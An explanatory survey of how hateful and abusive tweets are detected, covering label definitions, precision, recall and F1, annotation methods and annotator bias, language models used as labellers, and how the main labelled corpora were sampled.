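# Detecting hateful and abusive tweets: sentiment and hate-speech classifiers, their labelled corpora and their known errors

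## Negative sentiment, abuse and hate are different labels

Hate-speech detection is the use of software to decide whether a text attacks people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. Much of the research concerns tweets, the short posts on Twitter (now called X). A program called a classifier reads the words of a tweet and returns either a label, such as "hateful" or "neutral", or a score, usually between 0 and 1, that the user must convert into a label. Sentiment analysis is a broader task that also uses classifiers, in this case to judge whether a text expresses positive, negative or neutral feeling. Hate is often angry, and researchers have long used negative sentiment as a clue to it, but a tweet can have either label without the other.

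### What each label means

Sentiment, also called polarity, is the feeling a text expresses, regardless of its target. Researchers usually sort it into two classes, positive and negative, or three, with neutral added. *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech* (2021) gives the example "I am sick and tired of this stupid situation". The sentence is negative and rather rude, but it attacks nobody because its target is a situation.

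In *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), annotators sorted 240,000 tweets posted on one day in September 2022 into three classes. They marked a tweet as hateful if it promoted violence, or if it attacked, abused or threatened a person or group because of a perceived characteristic such as gender or race. They marked it as offensive if it contained insults, threats or swearing but was not hateful, and as neutral otherwise. "I hate women" is one of the hateful examples, and "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is an offensive one. A threat can therefore fall into either class, depending on whether the writer threatens someone as a member of a group. Other projects draw the boundary elsewhere, so a tweet labelled hateful in one corpus may be labelled offensive in another.

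Abusive language is the umbrella term for offensive language and hate speech. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) sorted abuse by whether the writer addresses a specific person or a general group, and whether the abuse is explicit or implicit. Explicit abuse is plain from the words, as with a slur. Implicit abuse relies on ambiguous terms, euphemism or sarcasm, so implicit hate is hate without slurs or openly hostile words. Implicit abuse is harder for both people and software to detect because it may contain no single word that identifies it as abuse. The terminology is not settled. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, a 2021 review, treats offensive language as the wider category, on the ground that "abusive" implies intent.

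Toxicity concerns how a comment affects a conversation. The term became common largely through Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Such a comment need not target a group. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of 110 million messages from the social network Parler, therefore measured hate speech with a list of slurs and similar terms, and toxicity separately with an open-source classifier called Detoxify. A message calling a named person a liar, among other insults, got a toxicity score of 0.84. A demand to throw some unnamed people in prison got 0.51, and a call to boycott Amazon got 0.10. Hartmann, Tonneau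 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that a score of this type does not correspond to the severity of a comment or to the share of annotators who would object to it.

Four invented tweets show how sentiment and hate come apart.

| Tweet | Sentiment | Abuse label |
|---|---|---|
| "Forty minutes on a freezing platform and still no 7:12. Dreadful service." | Negative | Neutral: a complaint about a train |
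| "Our town will be so lovely once every immigrant family has gone back. Can't wait!" | Positive wording | Hateful: a call to expel a group |
| "You're an idiot, Dave, and so is anyone who listens to you." | Negative | Offensive: an insult with no group characteristic in it |
| "The racist chanting at last night's match was vile. I'm ashamed of our fans." | Negative | Neutral: a condemnation of racism |

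A filter that removed every negative tweet would delete the first, third and fourth and keep the only hateful one. Hate and negative sentiment overlap more in real collections, but far from completely. In *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019), a sentiment tool scored about 32% of the hate tweets as negative, against 22% of the harmless ones. The share of hate scored as negative varies a good deal with the material. *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech* (2018) reports roughly 75% for a collection of Dutch racist posts.

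### Who uses the scores, and what mistakes cost them

A false positive is a harmless post that a classifier flags as hateful, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. How much each error matters depends on what happens to flagged posts.

Social media platforms use classifiers to remove posts or to choose which posts a human moderator should see first. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and described two errors, over-moderation and under-moderation. Over-moderation takes away a legitimate speaker's chance to take part. It can affect the people whom hate speech targets, since the services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. Under-moderation leaves users exposed to abuse, and some of them give up on the platform. A false positive silences someone if nobody reviews it,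 but only wastes a little of a moderator's time if every flag is checked. Wrong removals are a risk with any automated moderation, not only hate-speech detection. In autumn 2026 the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms, and Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, as Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*.

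Researchers who count hate need an accurate total because they do not act on single tweets. False positives raise the count and false negatives lower it, but the largest distortions come from counting the wrong label. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026) examined 5,457 hostile items from seven social media influence operations and found that half of them expressed hate towards an identity group. The rest was partisan attack or invective about other countries. Reporting all the hostile items as hate speech would have doubled the figure. Researchers are strongly tempted to do something similar with toxicity scores because the scores have been cheap and easy to get. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found 50 that used it to measure online discourse. They criticise studies that use the toxicity score to answer a question about hate speech without mentioning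 the difference. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Developers of language models are a third group of users. They score the documents they plan to train on and discard the worst. *Apertus* (2025), for example, trained toxicity classifiers for nine languages and dropped the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each, regardless of how many were toxic. False negatives leave abusive text in the training data, and false positives remove harmless text unevenly. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared several filters and found that those based on rules or classifiers affected mentions of women most. The 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues also reports losses of African-American English and LGBTQIA+ content, and argues that models trained on the remaining text will understand those communities less well. Users don't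 see the missing text, so they don't complain about it as they might about a wrongly deleted post.

### Measuring the errors

Building and checking a classifier takes two sets of labelled tweets. The classifier learns how words relate to labels from the training set. The builders keep the test set separate and use it only to compare the classifier's output with the human labels. If they tested on the training tweets, a program that had merely memorised them would look perfect. If the classifier returns scores, the builders also need a threshold, the score at which a tweet counts as hateful.

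Annotator agreement is the extent to which different people give the same tweet the same label. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. For *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues had annotators complete practice rounds of 100 posts until they reached an alpha of 0.7 before labelling the real sample.

Suppose annotators marked 100 of the 1,000 tweets in a test set as hateful, and the classifier flags 120 at its chosen threshold. A confusion matrix compares the annotators' labels with the classifier's.

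| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful** | 60 true positives | 40 false negatives | 100 |
| **Not hateful** | 60 false positives | 840 true negatives | 900 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, is 60 / 120 = 0.50. Recall, the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags, is 60 / 100 = 0.60. Precision should matter a great deal to a platform that deletes flagged tweets automatically, because half of the deletions here would be mistakes. A researcher who used the 120 flags as the number of hateful tweets would overestimate it by 20%. If the classifier had wrongly flagged as many tweets as it missed, the total would have been correct, but many individual labels would still have been wrong.

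Accuracy, the share of all tweets with the correct label, is 900 / 1,000 = 90%, which sounds good until one notices that a program that never flagged anything would also score 90%. The usual single figure is therefore F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 ≈ 0.55

The harmonic mean of two numbers stays near the lower one. A program that flagged all 1,000 tweets would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those two scores is 0.55, the same as the real classifier's F1, but the program's F1 is only 0.18.

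Even F1 can be misleading when it pools several classes. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, trained a classifier to separate hateful, offensive and other tweets, with an overall F1 of 0.90. For the hateful class alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. Only 5% of the tweets were hateful, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on the easier classes. F1 can also be low because a tool measures something different from the human label. In a comparison that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective's scores for congressional tweets reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human labels for political incivility, at any threshold.

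Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the invented example, which has 100 hateful tweets, a stricter threshold might flag 40 tweets, 30 of them hateful, for a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.30. A looser one might flag 320, 80 of them hateful, for a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.80. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a curve, and average precision is the area under it. It can also be calculated by ranking the tweets by score, computing the precision from the top of the list down to each hateful tweet, and averaging those values. If the hateful tweets among six are ranked first, third and sixth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and average precision is 0.72. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of hateful tweets in the set.

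In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested the best available classifiers on representative samples of real tweets in eight languages and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. They also tried GPT-5.1, OpenAI's large language model. It returned one label per tweet instead of a score, which left no threshold to adjust, and it caught much of the hate only by also flagging a great many harmless tweets. These results are partly because hate is far rarer on Twitter than the 10% in the invented test set, and precision falls as hate becomes rarer.

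### From word lists to written policies

The simplest detector is a list of words, but it has low precision. When Davidson and colleagues collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of expressions that internet users had identified as hate speech, only 5% of the tweets were judged hateful by a majority of annotators. Word lists are still used, as the Parler study shows. Trained classifiers came next. Davidson's team built one typical of the period, a logistic regression model that weighed short sequences of words along with grammar, readability and a sentiment score. Researchers then turned to encoder models such as BERT, which learn to represent text as numbers by training on large amounts of ordinary writing. A developer then trains them further on labelled tweets. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) describes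 a BERT-based project that covered nine languages. Large language models can classify tweets without training on labelled examples. In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task, and one of the prompts in *AfriHate* (2025) consists of little more than definitions of hate, abuse and neutral language, the tweet, and the question of which definition applies. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are language models trained to flag content that breaks a written policy, which the user supplies with the text. Platforms are also adopting large language models. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported in June that Meta intended to shift more of its human review work to them by the end of the year. A developer can now change the definition of hate by editing the prompt, whereas an encoder model would need newly labelled tweets. As Hartmann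 and colleagues observe of guard models, this lets whoever writes the prompt choose the definition.

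## Writing the definition and labelling the tweets

A classifier learns to reproduce the judgements in its training labels, which annotators assign using a particular definition of hate. No definition is generally accepted. According to *xList-Hate* (2026), legal, institutional and scholarly definitions differ in what they cover and in how serious a text must be to count, and these differences carry over into labelled datasets. Anyone starting a labelling project therefore has to settle several questions about the definition, and the answers determine which tweets the classifier flags.

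### The choices in a definition

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions down into 14 elements. Thirteen of the definitions came from the research literature, three from the policies of Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, two from official documents and two from the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini.

Four of the elements are foundational: a form of communication, such as text or speech; a target, either a person or a group; problematic content, such as an insult or a threat; and an addressed attribute, the shared characteristic for which the writer attacks the target. Calling a politician the dumbest in the country has the first three but no addressed attribute, so Melis and colleagues class it as offensive language. Another four add detail about the possible forms of communication, what makes someone a member of the target group,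 the kinds of problematic content, and which attributes count. The remaining six add new information: harm to society, harm to individuals, exceptions, implicit hate, examples and references to laws.

Most of the 20 definitions list attributes, but the lists differ. A code of conduct between the European Commission and internet companies covers race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin. It omits gender and sexual orientation, so an annotator who followed it strictly could not label "I hate women", one of the hateful examples in *HateDay*, as hate speech. All three platforms include caste, and YouTube adds veterans and the victims of major violent events. Many researchers take their list from the law. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, describes "quasi-legal" definitions, which treat hate speech as abuse of protected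 groups and take those groups from statutes such as Britain's Equality Act of 2010. Several lists end with "or other characteristic", so the annotator has to decide what else counts. The definition that Davidson and colleagues used in 2017 has no list, so "a targeted group" could in principle include football fans.

Political affiliation is the most awkward case. Only one of the 20 definitions names political opinion, a 2021 text by Mandl and colleagues that also includes social status and health. A tweet calling all of a party's voters vermin is hateful under that definition and merely offensive under most of the others. One reason to leave political opinion out is that democratic debate consists largely of attacking people's opinions. The fact that people choose their opinions is not enough reason on its own, because they can also change their religion, which nearly every list protects.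 Including political opinion would have raised the hate total in *Manufactured Divisiveness*, because its partisan attacks would have counted as hate.

Definitions of hate speech rarely explain implicit hate. Melis and colleagues describe it as a message that leaves out the target, the problematic content or the attribute, so that the reader has to supply it. They credit only Gemini's definition with explaining it, although a 2017 definition by Gao and colleagues does cover language that threatens or demeans "explicitly or implicitly". If the guidelines do not mention implicit hate, some annotators will infer the missing part and others will label only what is written. Definitions also rarely state exceptions, which Melis and colleagues found only in Facebook's policy. Yet many hard cases are exceptions, such as criticism of immigration policy as opposed to abuse of immigrants.

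Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, call writing a definition a political task because it settles which groups deserve protection and which speech deserves a sanction. They recommend narrow definitions that state their intended country, culture and purpose. Melis and colleagues worry that the phrase "protected group" makes the definition of hate depend on a second definition, which varies with law and culture. They would allow a list as an addition, but base the definition itself on an attack motivated by characteristics that the attacker attributes to the whole group.

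### Does the wording change what a model flags?

Melis and colleagues then tested whether these choices affect how language models classify text with zero-shot prompting. They used three small open models, Llama-3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Flan-T5-XL, and three datasets. HateCheck consists of short, purpose-written test cases. *Learning from the Worst* contains difficult examples produced by people working in a loop with a classifier, and the *Measuring Hate Speech* corpus contains real social media comments. Each test set had 3,901 texts, 68% of them hateful.

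Melis and colleagues first gave each model a basic definition made of the four foundational elements, and versions with more detail about the form, the target or the content. They then took the best of these versions and added a list of attributes, possible consequences, exceptions and implicit hate in various combinations. For comparison, they also tried each dataset's own definition and a prompt with no definition. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful texts and the F1 for harmless ones, as a percentage.

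| Model | Dataset | No definition | Best definition tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | HateCheck | 84.8 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3 | *Learning from the Worst* | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3 | *Measuring Hate Speech* | 75.9 | 74.7 |
| Mistral | HateCheck | 78.6 | 81.7 |
| Mistral | *Learning from the Worst* | 56.1 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | *Measuring Hate Speech* | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Flan-T5 | HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.3 |
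| Flan-T5 | *Learning from the Worst* | 61.0 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5 | *Measuring Hate Speech* | 74.2 | 75.5 |

Flan-T5 improved on every dataset, Mistral on two and Llama-3 on one. The right-hand column overstates the benefit of the definitions, because each figure is the best of 18 attempts on the same test texts. Even so, Llama-3 did worse on HateCheck with every definition than with none, and its score with HateCheck's own definition was only 76.7. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3's training data included HateCheck.

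More detailed definitions were not reliably better. On HateCheck, Mistral's score fell almost steadily as the definition got longer in the first round, but its best result came in the second round, with a definition that included a list of attributes, consequences and implicit hate. With a definition, Llama-3 missed less hate but flagged more harmless text, whereas Mistral flagged less harmless text. Individual clauses tended to help with the cases they described. For example, an exception for merely offensive remarks reduced Mistral's errors on harmless texts that resemble hate.

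These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. But a definition that improves one model's labelling may still worsen another's, so the prompt needs testing on the model that will use it.

### One rulebook or many opinions

Human annotators also need instructions, whose form should depend on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators set their own views aside and apply one detailed rulebook. In descriptive labelling, they give their own views, so the dataset works like an opinion survey about each tweet.

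To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets from Davidson's corpus. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with full guidelines to consult. The third group, a control, got the prescriptive question with only a short definition. The table shows how often pairs of annotators agreed, along with Fleiss's kappa, an agreement measure that works like Krippendorff's alpha.

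| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group, which received only a short definition, agreed no more than the group asked for personal opinions, and the same posts tended to cause disagreement in both. People given a sentence or two of definition evidently fall back on their own views. Röttger and colleagues argue that the labels in many existing corpora likewise neither follow a stated rule nor properly record opinions.

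Prescriptive labelling suits a platform that must enforce one content policy, and also a researcher who wants to count hate, since a count needs a fixed definition. When annotators disagree, either one of them has misapplied the rules or the rules have a gap. The drawback is that someone has to write rules for cases nobody has seen yet, and annotators need time and training to use them. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. High agreement doesn't prove that the rules are right, either. As Fortuna and colleagues point out, three annotators who all prefer cats to dogs agree perfectly, but their agreement reflects a preference they share.

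Descriptive labelling suits researchers studying how different people perceive abuse, and platforms that want to predict how their users would receive a decision. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends looser criteria here, to leave room for opinion. But descriptive labelling needs a suitable sample of annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of views on each tweet would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators, far more than most projects can afford. It is also hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless click, because there is no correct answer to check it against.

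Improving the question put to annotators sometimes helps more than adding to their guidelines. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. When they asked annotators for a single overall judgement in a pilot, kappa was only 0.175. They then split the task into two questions, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrays these groups negatively. Krippendorff's alpha was then 0.49 in a later pilot and 0.43 in the main round. The figures come from different rounds and slightly different statistics, so the exact gain is uncertain. The split also showed that annotators disagreed mostly over whether the portrayal was negative.

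### Who the annotators are

If annotators fall back on their own views, the labels will depend on whom the project recruits. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, and then measured their beliefs with questionnaires. For the five posts that were hostile to Black people, ratings of racism had a correlation of −0.57 with annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs. People with more racist beliefs tended to see markedly less racism in these posts. The correlation was −0.47 for the belief that offensive speech should not be restricted, −0.44 for conservative politics and 0.53 for the belief that hate speech does harm.

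Demographic differences were smaller. Black annotators gave the five posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59, and the two groups' ratings of racism did not differ significantly. A project that balanced its annotators by race alone would therefore leave much of the variation. More conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more toxic, so the direction of the effect also depended on the text. In a second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts, closer to an ordinary labelling project, the associations for anti-Black posts were weaker but in the same direction. By design, annotators in both studies gave their opinions without being given a definition. Full guidelines would probably reduce such effects, though Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines cannot eliminate them.

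The target of a post also affects how annotators label it. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed about 136,000 labels from the *Measuring Hate Speech* corpus, which records the characteristics of both the annotators and the groups under attack. For each pairing of an annotator characteristic with a target group, such as young annotators and posts about disabled people, they compared those annotators' labels with everyone else's labels for the same posts. They found significant differences in 900 of 1,950 pairings, or 46%. Teenagers and young adults generally flagged less hate than other annotators, and middle-aged and older people flagged more. In 16 pairings, annotators differed significantly from others when labelling attacks on their own group, flagging more hate in ten and less in six. Most of the differences were mild, and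 there is no correct label by which to judge either side biased.

### When five annotators split three to two

Suppose five annotators read an invented tweet: "Lovely to see the new families on our street keeping the pest controllers in work." Three call it hateful because they read it as a sneer at immigrants, while the other two disagree because the writer never says who the families are. The researchers have to turn these five answers into training data for a classifier.

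Majority vote labels the tweet hateful and discards the dissenting votes, so the training set does not distinguish it from a tweet that all five annotators called hateful. The label also depends on which annotators are chosen. If 60% of all potential annotators would call the tweet hateful, a random panel of five would still return a majority for "not hateful" about 32% of the time. Some evidence supports majority vote when the annotators share clear instructions. In the TikTok study, an expert who had not seen the crowd's labels agreed with the majority on 88% of a sample of comments, and agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with one another.

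A soft label keeps the proportion, in this case 0.6. During training, the developer penalises the classifier's estimated probability p by this amount:

loss = −[0.6 × log p + 0.4 × log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, so the classifier learns to make uncertain predictions for tweets like this one. With a majority label the loss would be −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training would push the classifier towards certainty. A soft label doesn't record who the two dissenters were, and they may have been careless or may have been the only two who knew the street. With only five votes, 0.6 is also a rough estimate of how a larger group would vote.

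A measurement scale keeps more detail than a single hate-speech label. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) builds one for the *Measuring Hate Speech* corpus, in which 11,143 annotators in the United States labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, covering sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, whether the comment ranks a group as inferior or superior, whether it attacks or defends the group, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether it is hate speech. The scale runs from supportive messages and counterspeech, through neutral text and bias, to dehumanisation, violence and calls for genocide.

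A statistical model named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch turns the answers into a score. For two neighbouring answers to a question, such as "agree" (k − 1) and "strongly agree" (k), it takes the logarithm of the odds that an annotator gives the more hateful one:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The terms are as follows:

- θₙ is the hatefulness of comment n, which is the score the researchers want.
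- δᵢ is the difficulty of question i. A comment must be much more extreme to get a "yes" for genocide than for disrespect.
- αⱼ is the severity of annotator j. Confusingly, a higher value means that the annotator is slower to call things hateful.
- τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer k from the answer below it.

The software estimates all these values together from the whole corpus. This works only if the annotators' workloads overlap, so Kennedy and colleagues gave each person 26 comments, including six from a common reference set.

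If the example has a single yes-or-no question, with δ and τ both 0, a vote of three to two gives θ = 0.41 + α, where 0.41 is about the logarithm of the odds, 1.5. If all five annotators have average severity (α = 0), the tweet scores 0.41. If they are all slow to flag (α = 1), it scores 1.41, and if they are all quick to flag (α = −1), it scores −0.59. In all three cases, majority vote would label the tweet "hateful" and the soft label would be 0.6. Under this model, annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. For a tweet with a score of 0.4, a quick annotator (α = −1) has an 80% chance of answering "yes" and a slow one (α = 1) has a 35% chance. Kennedy and colleagues therefore ask annotators to be consistent in their own answers, but do not require them to agree with each other.

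The scores have a reported reliability of 94%, enough to separate five or six levels of hatefulness. Scores calculated from the predictions of an encoder model, trained to predict the ten answers, had a correlation of 0.84 with the human-based scores, compared with 0.66 for Jigsaw's toxicity score.

The scale requires annotators to answer ten questions per comment, and a platform must still choose a cut-off before it can remove anything. The formula also rests on a strong assumption, that each annotator's severity is the same for every target. Differences that Giorgi and colleagues found in the same corpus suggest that many people are stricter about some groups than others, and correcting for a single severity cannot fully remove a bias that changes with the target.

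### Language models as annotators

Large language models can now label a whole corpus for a few dollars, and they spare people from reading abuse all day. Hakimi and colleagues paid $316 for 3,800 human labels and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label about 26,000 comments. They trained the same encoder models on each set and tested them against the majority labels of human annotators. On one German encoder, macro-F1 was 0.77 with GPT-5.2's labels and 0.73 with human labels. GPT-5.2's labels also gave better results on two of the other three encoders. Using soft labels in the test did not change the ranking. With 3,800 labels from each source, GPT-5.2's were still about as good as the human ones or slightly better, so the larger number of labels was not the only reason for the advantage.

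The form of the question changed GPT-5.2's labels, as it had changed people's. GPT-5.2 marked 30% of the comments as hostile to immigrants when asked for one overall judgement, and 22% when asked the two-part question, which also moved its labels closer to the human ones on most topics. Border control was an exception. GPT-5.2 flagged 49 percentage points more comments on that topic than people did, even with the two-part question, and the other variants that Hakimi and colleagues tried over-flagged it by similar margins. The topic had too few comments to affect the overall F1 score, so nobody would have noticed the problem from that score alone.

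The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 0.90, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would therefore catch fewer of these mistakes.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the Rasch model to look for systematic differences between language models and human annotators. They gave the *Measuring Hate Speech* questions to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and placed them on the same scale as the human annotators. All nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag it less readily than the less capable ones. The nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more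 freely than their other answers would predict, but they interpreted the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide more literally than people did.

A scale built from the models' answers alone still ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A language model may therefore work well for finding the worst posts in a collection but poorly for counting how many exceed a threshold set by people. The order of the questions also affected the models' answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol put genocide first and sentiment last, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers.

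The models' strictness also varied with the target. Relative to their general severity, all nine had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared language-model systems across 125 groups and found that they differed systematically in where they placed the boundary of harmful content. Switching models mid-project could therefore change which groups appear to receive the most hate.

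There is less evidence that language models side with particular kinds of annotator. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, tested three earlier models on four datasets about toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models' agreement with annotators differed between demographic groups by about 5% at most, and the direction of the difference changed from one dataset to another. Disagreement among the human annotators about a text was by far the best predictor of whether a model would match any one of them.

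Brown and colleagues asked whose opinions the models share, and a model can do well on that question and still be biased against the people who write the tweets. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on language models' labels put tweets in African American English into categories such as hate and abuse more often than tweets in Standard American English, with more false positives. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt increased the rate at which they were put there.

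A developer also can't easily recreate a varied panel by telling a model to answer as, say, a young atheist or an older Christian. Giorgi and colleagues tried this with an open model called Solar, giving it the profile of each human annotator in turn. Its labels differed significantly in only 3.3% of the pairings of annotator and target, compared with 46% for people. Where both the model and the people showed a bias, the two biases had almost no correlation in strength or direction. Solar is a small model from before 2025, and larger ones may respond more to such instructions, but developers would still need to check a simulated panel against a real one before using it for descriptive labelling.

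It is also hard to score a language model against people who disagree among themselves. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025) objects that the usual agreement statistics treat every human disagreement as an error. Agreement among several models can't replace comparison with people, since the models may share the same tendencies. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found that on a related task, judging replies to hate speech, language models agreed more with one another than with human experts. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that people are still essential for labelling the test set, even when a language model labels the training data. The test set should be large enough to compare human and model labels by topic, dialect and target.

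## The labelled corpora and how their tweets were chosen

A labelling project also has to decide which tweets its annotators will see. A random sample would represent Twitter best, but hate is so rare that an annotator could label hundreds of tweets before reaching a hateful one. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) put the share of abusive tweets between 0.1% and 3%, depending on the kind of abuse.

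Finding hateful tweets by labelling a random sample is expensive. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, paid about $5,000 to have three people label each of 9,667 tweets, or roughly 52 cents a tweet. At that price, finding 1,000 hateful tweets would mean labelling 100,000 tweets for about $52,000 if 1% of tweets are hateful, or a million tweets for more than $500,000 if 0.1% are. Nearly every project therefore looks for tweets that are more likely than average to be hateful, and the search method largely determines what kinds of hate end up in the corpus.

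### Ways to find hateful tweets

Researchers usually find candidate tweets by keyword search. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from the Hatebase list and found 33,458 users who had used them. They downloaded those users' 85.4 million past tweets and drew about 25,000 that contained a listed term. Many harmless tweets matched because the list included words such as "bird" and "charlie". The search also missed any hateful tweet that contained none of the listed terms.

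Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, first searched manually for common slurs and noted which other words and hashtags kept turning up. They then collected 136,052 tweets with 17 search terms and labelled 16,914 of them. Some of the terms were slurs, but others were subjects that people argued about, such as "immigrant", "gamergate" and "MKR". MKR is the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets.

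For *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) built their corpus, OLID, by searching for tweets that contained plain phrases. They tested several and dropped those that found few offensive tweets, such as "they are", for which only 5.9% of the trial tweets were offensive. In the full corpus, the figure was 32.4% for "he is" and 38.0% for "liberals". They wanted about 30% of the corpus to be offensive, and they took half of the tweets from political searches because politics produces more insults. The share of offensive tweets in OLID, 32.9%, is therefore a result of how they chose the tweets and doesn't show how much of Twitter is offensive.

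Researchers can also build a corpus by choosing accounts first, instead of searching all of Twitter for keywords. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) did this in *Latent Hatred* to find implicit hate, which lists of slurs are bad at finding. They took eight ideologies from a report on US hate groups by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, and chose the three most-followed Twitter accounts for each. From these accounts they collected 4.7 million tweets posted between 2015 and 2017. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, then removed any that an existing classifier marked as offensive or that contained a listed slur or swear word. Annotators marked 4,909 of the remaining tweets they read as implicit hate and 933 as explicit hate.

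This method finds hate that a keyword search would miss, but the original tweets all come from the timelines of a couple of dozen accounts. A classifier trained on them may learn the slogans of American extremist groups and still miss the same prejudice in an ordinary user's words. Some kinds of implicit hate were also scarce, with 134 ironic tweets and 57 threatening ones. ElSherief and colleagues raised these numbers to 797 and 666 by using a classifier to find likely candidates and by adding posts from two other corpora. They warn that tweets found by a classifier may be easier than average to classify, and that the added posts may contain quirks that reveal the label.

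Founta and colleagues tried to stay closer to a random sample. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017, removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets, and drew about 70,000 at random. They then added about 10,000 "boosted" tweets, each with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. Only about 4% of the random sample was abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of an equal mix of random and boosted tweets. The boosted tweets are a good source of angry swearing, but polite or cheerful hate, such as the first section's invented tweet about a town without immigrants, could enter only through the random sample, which contains little hate of any kind.

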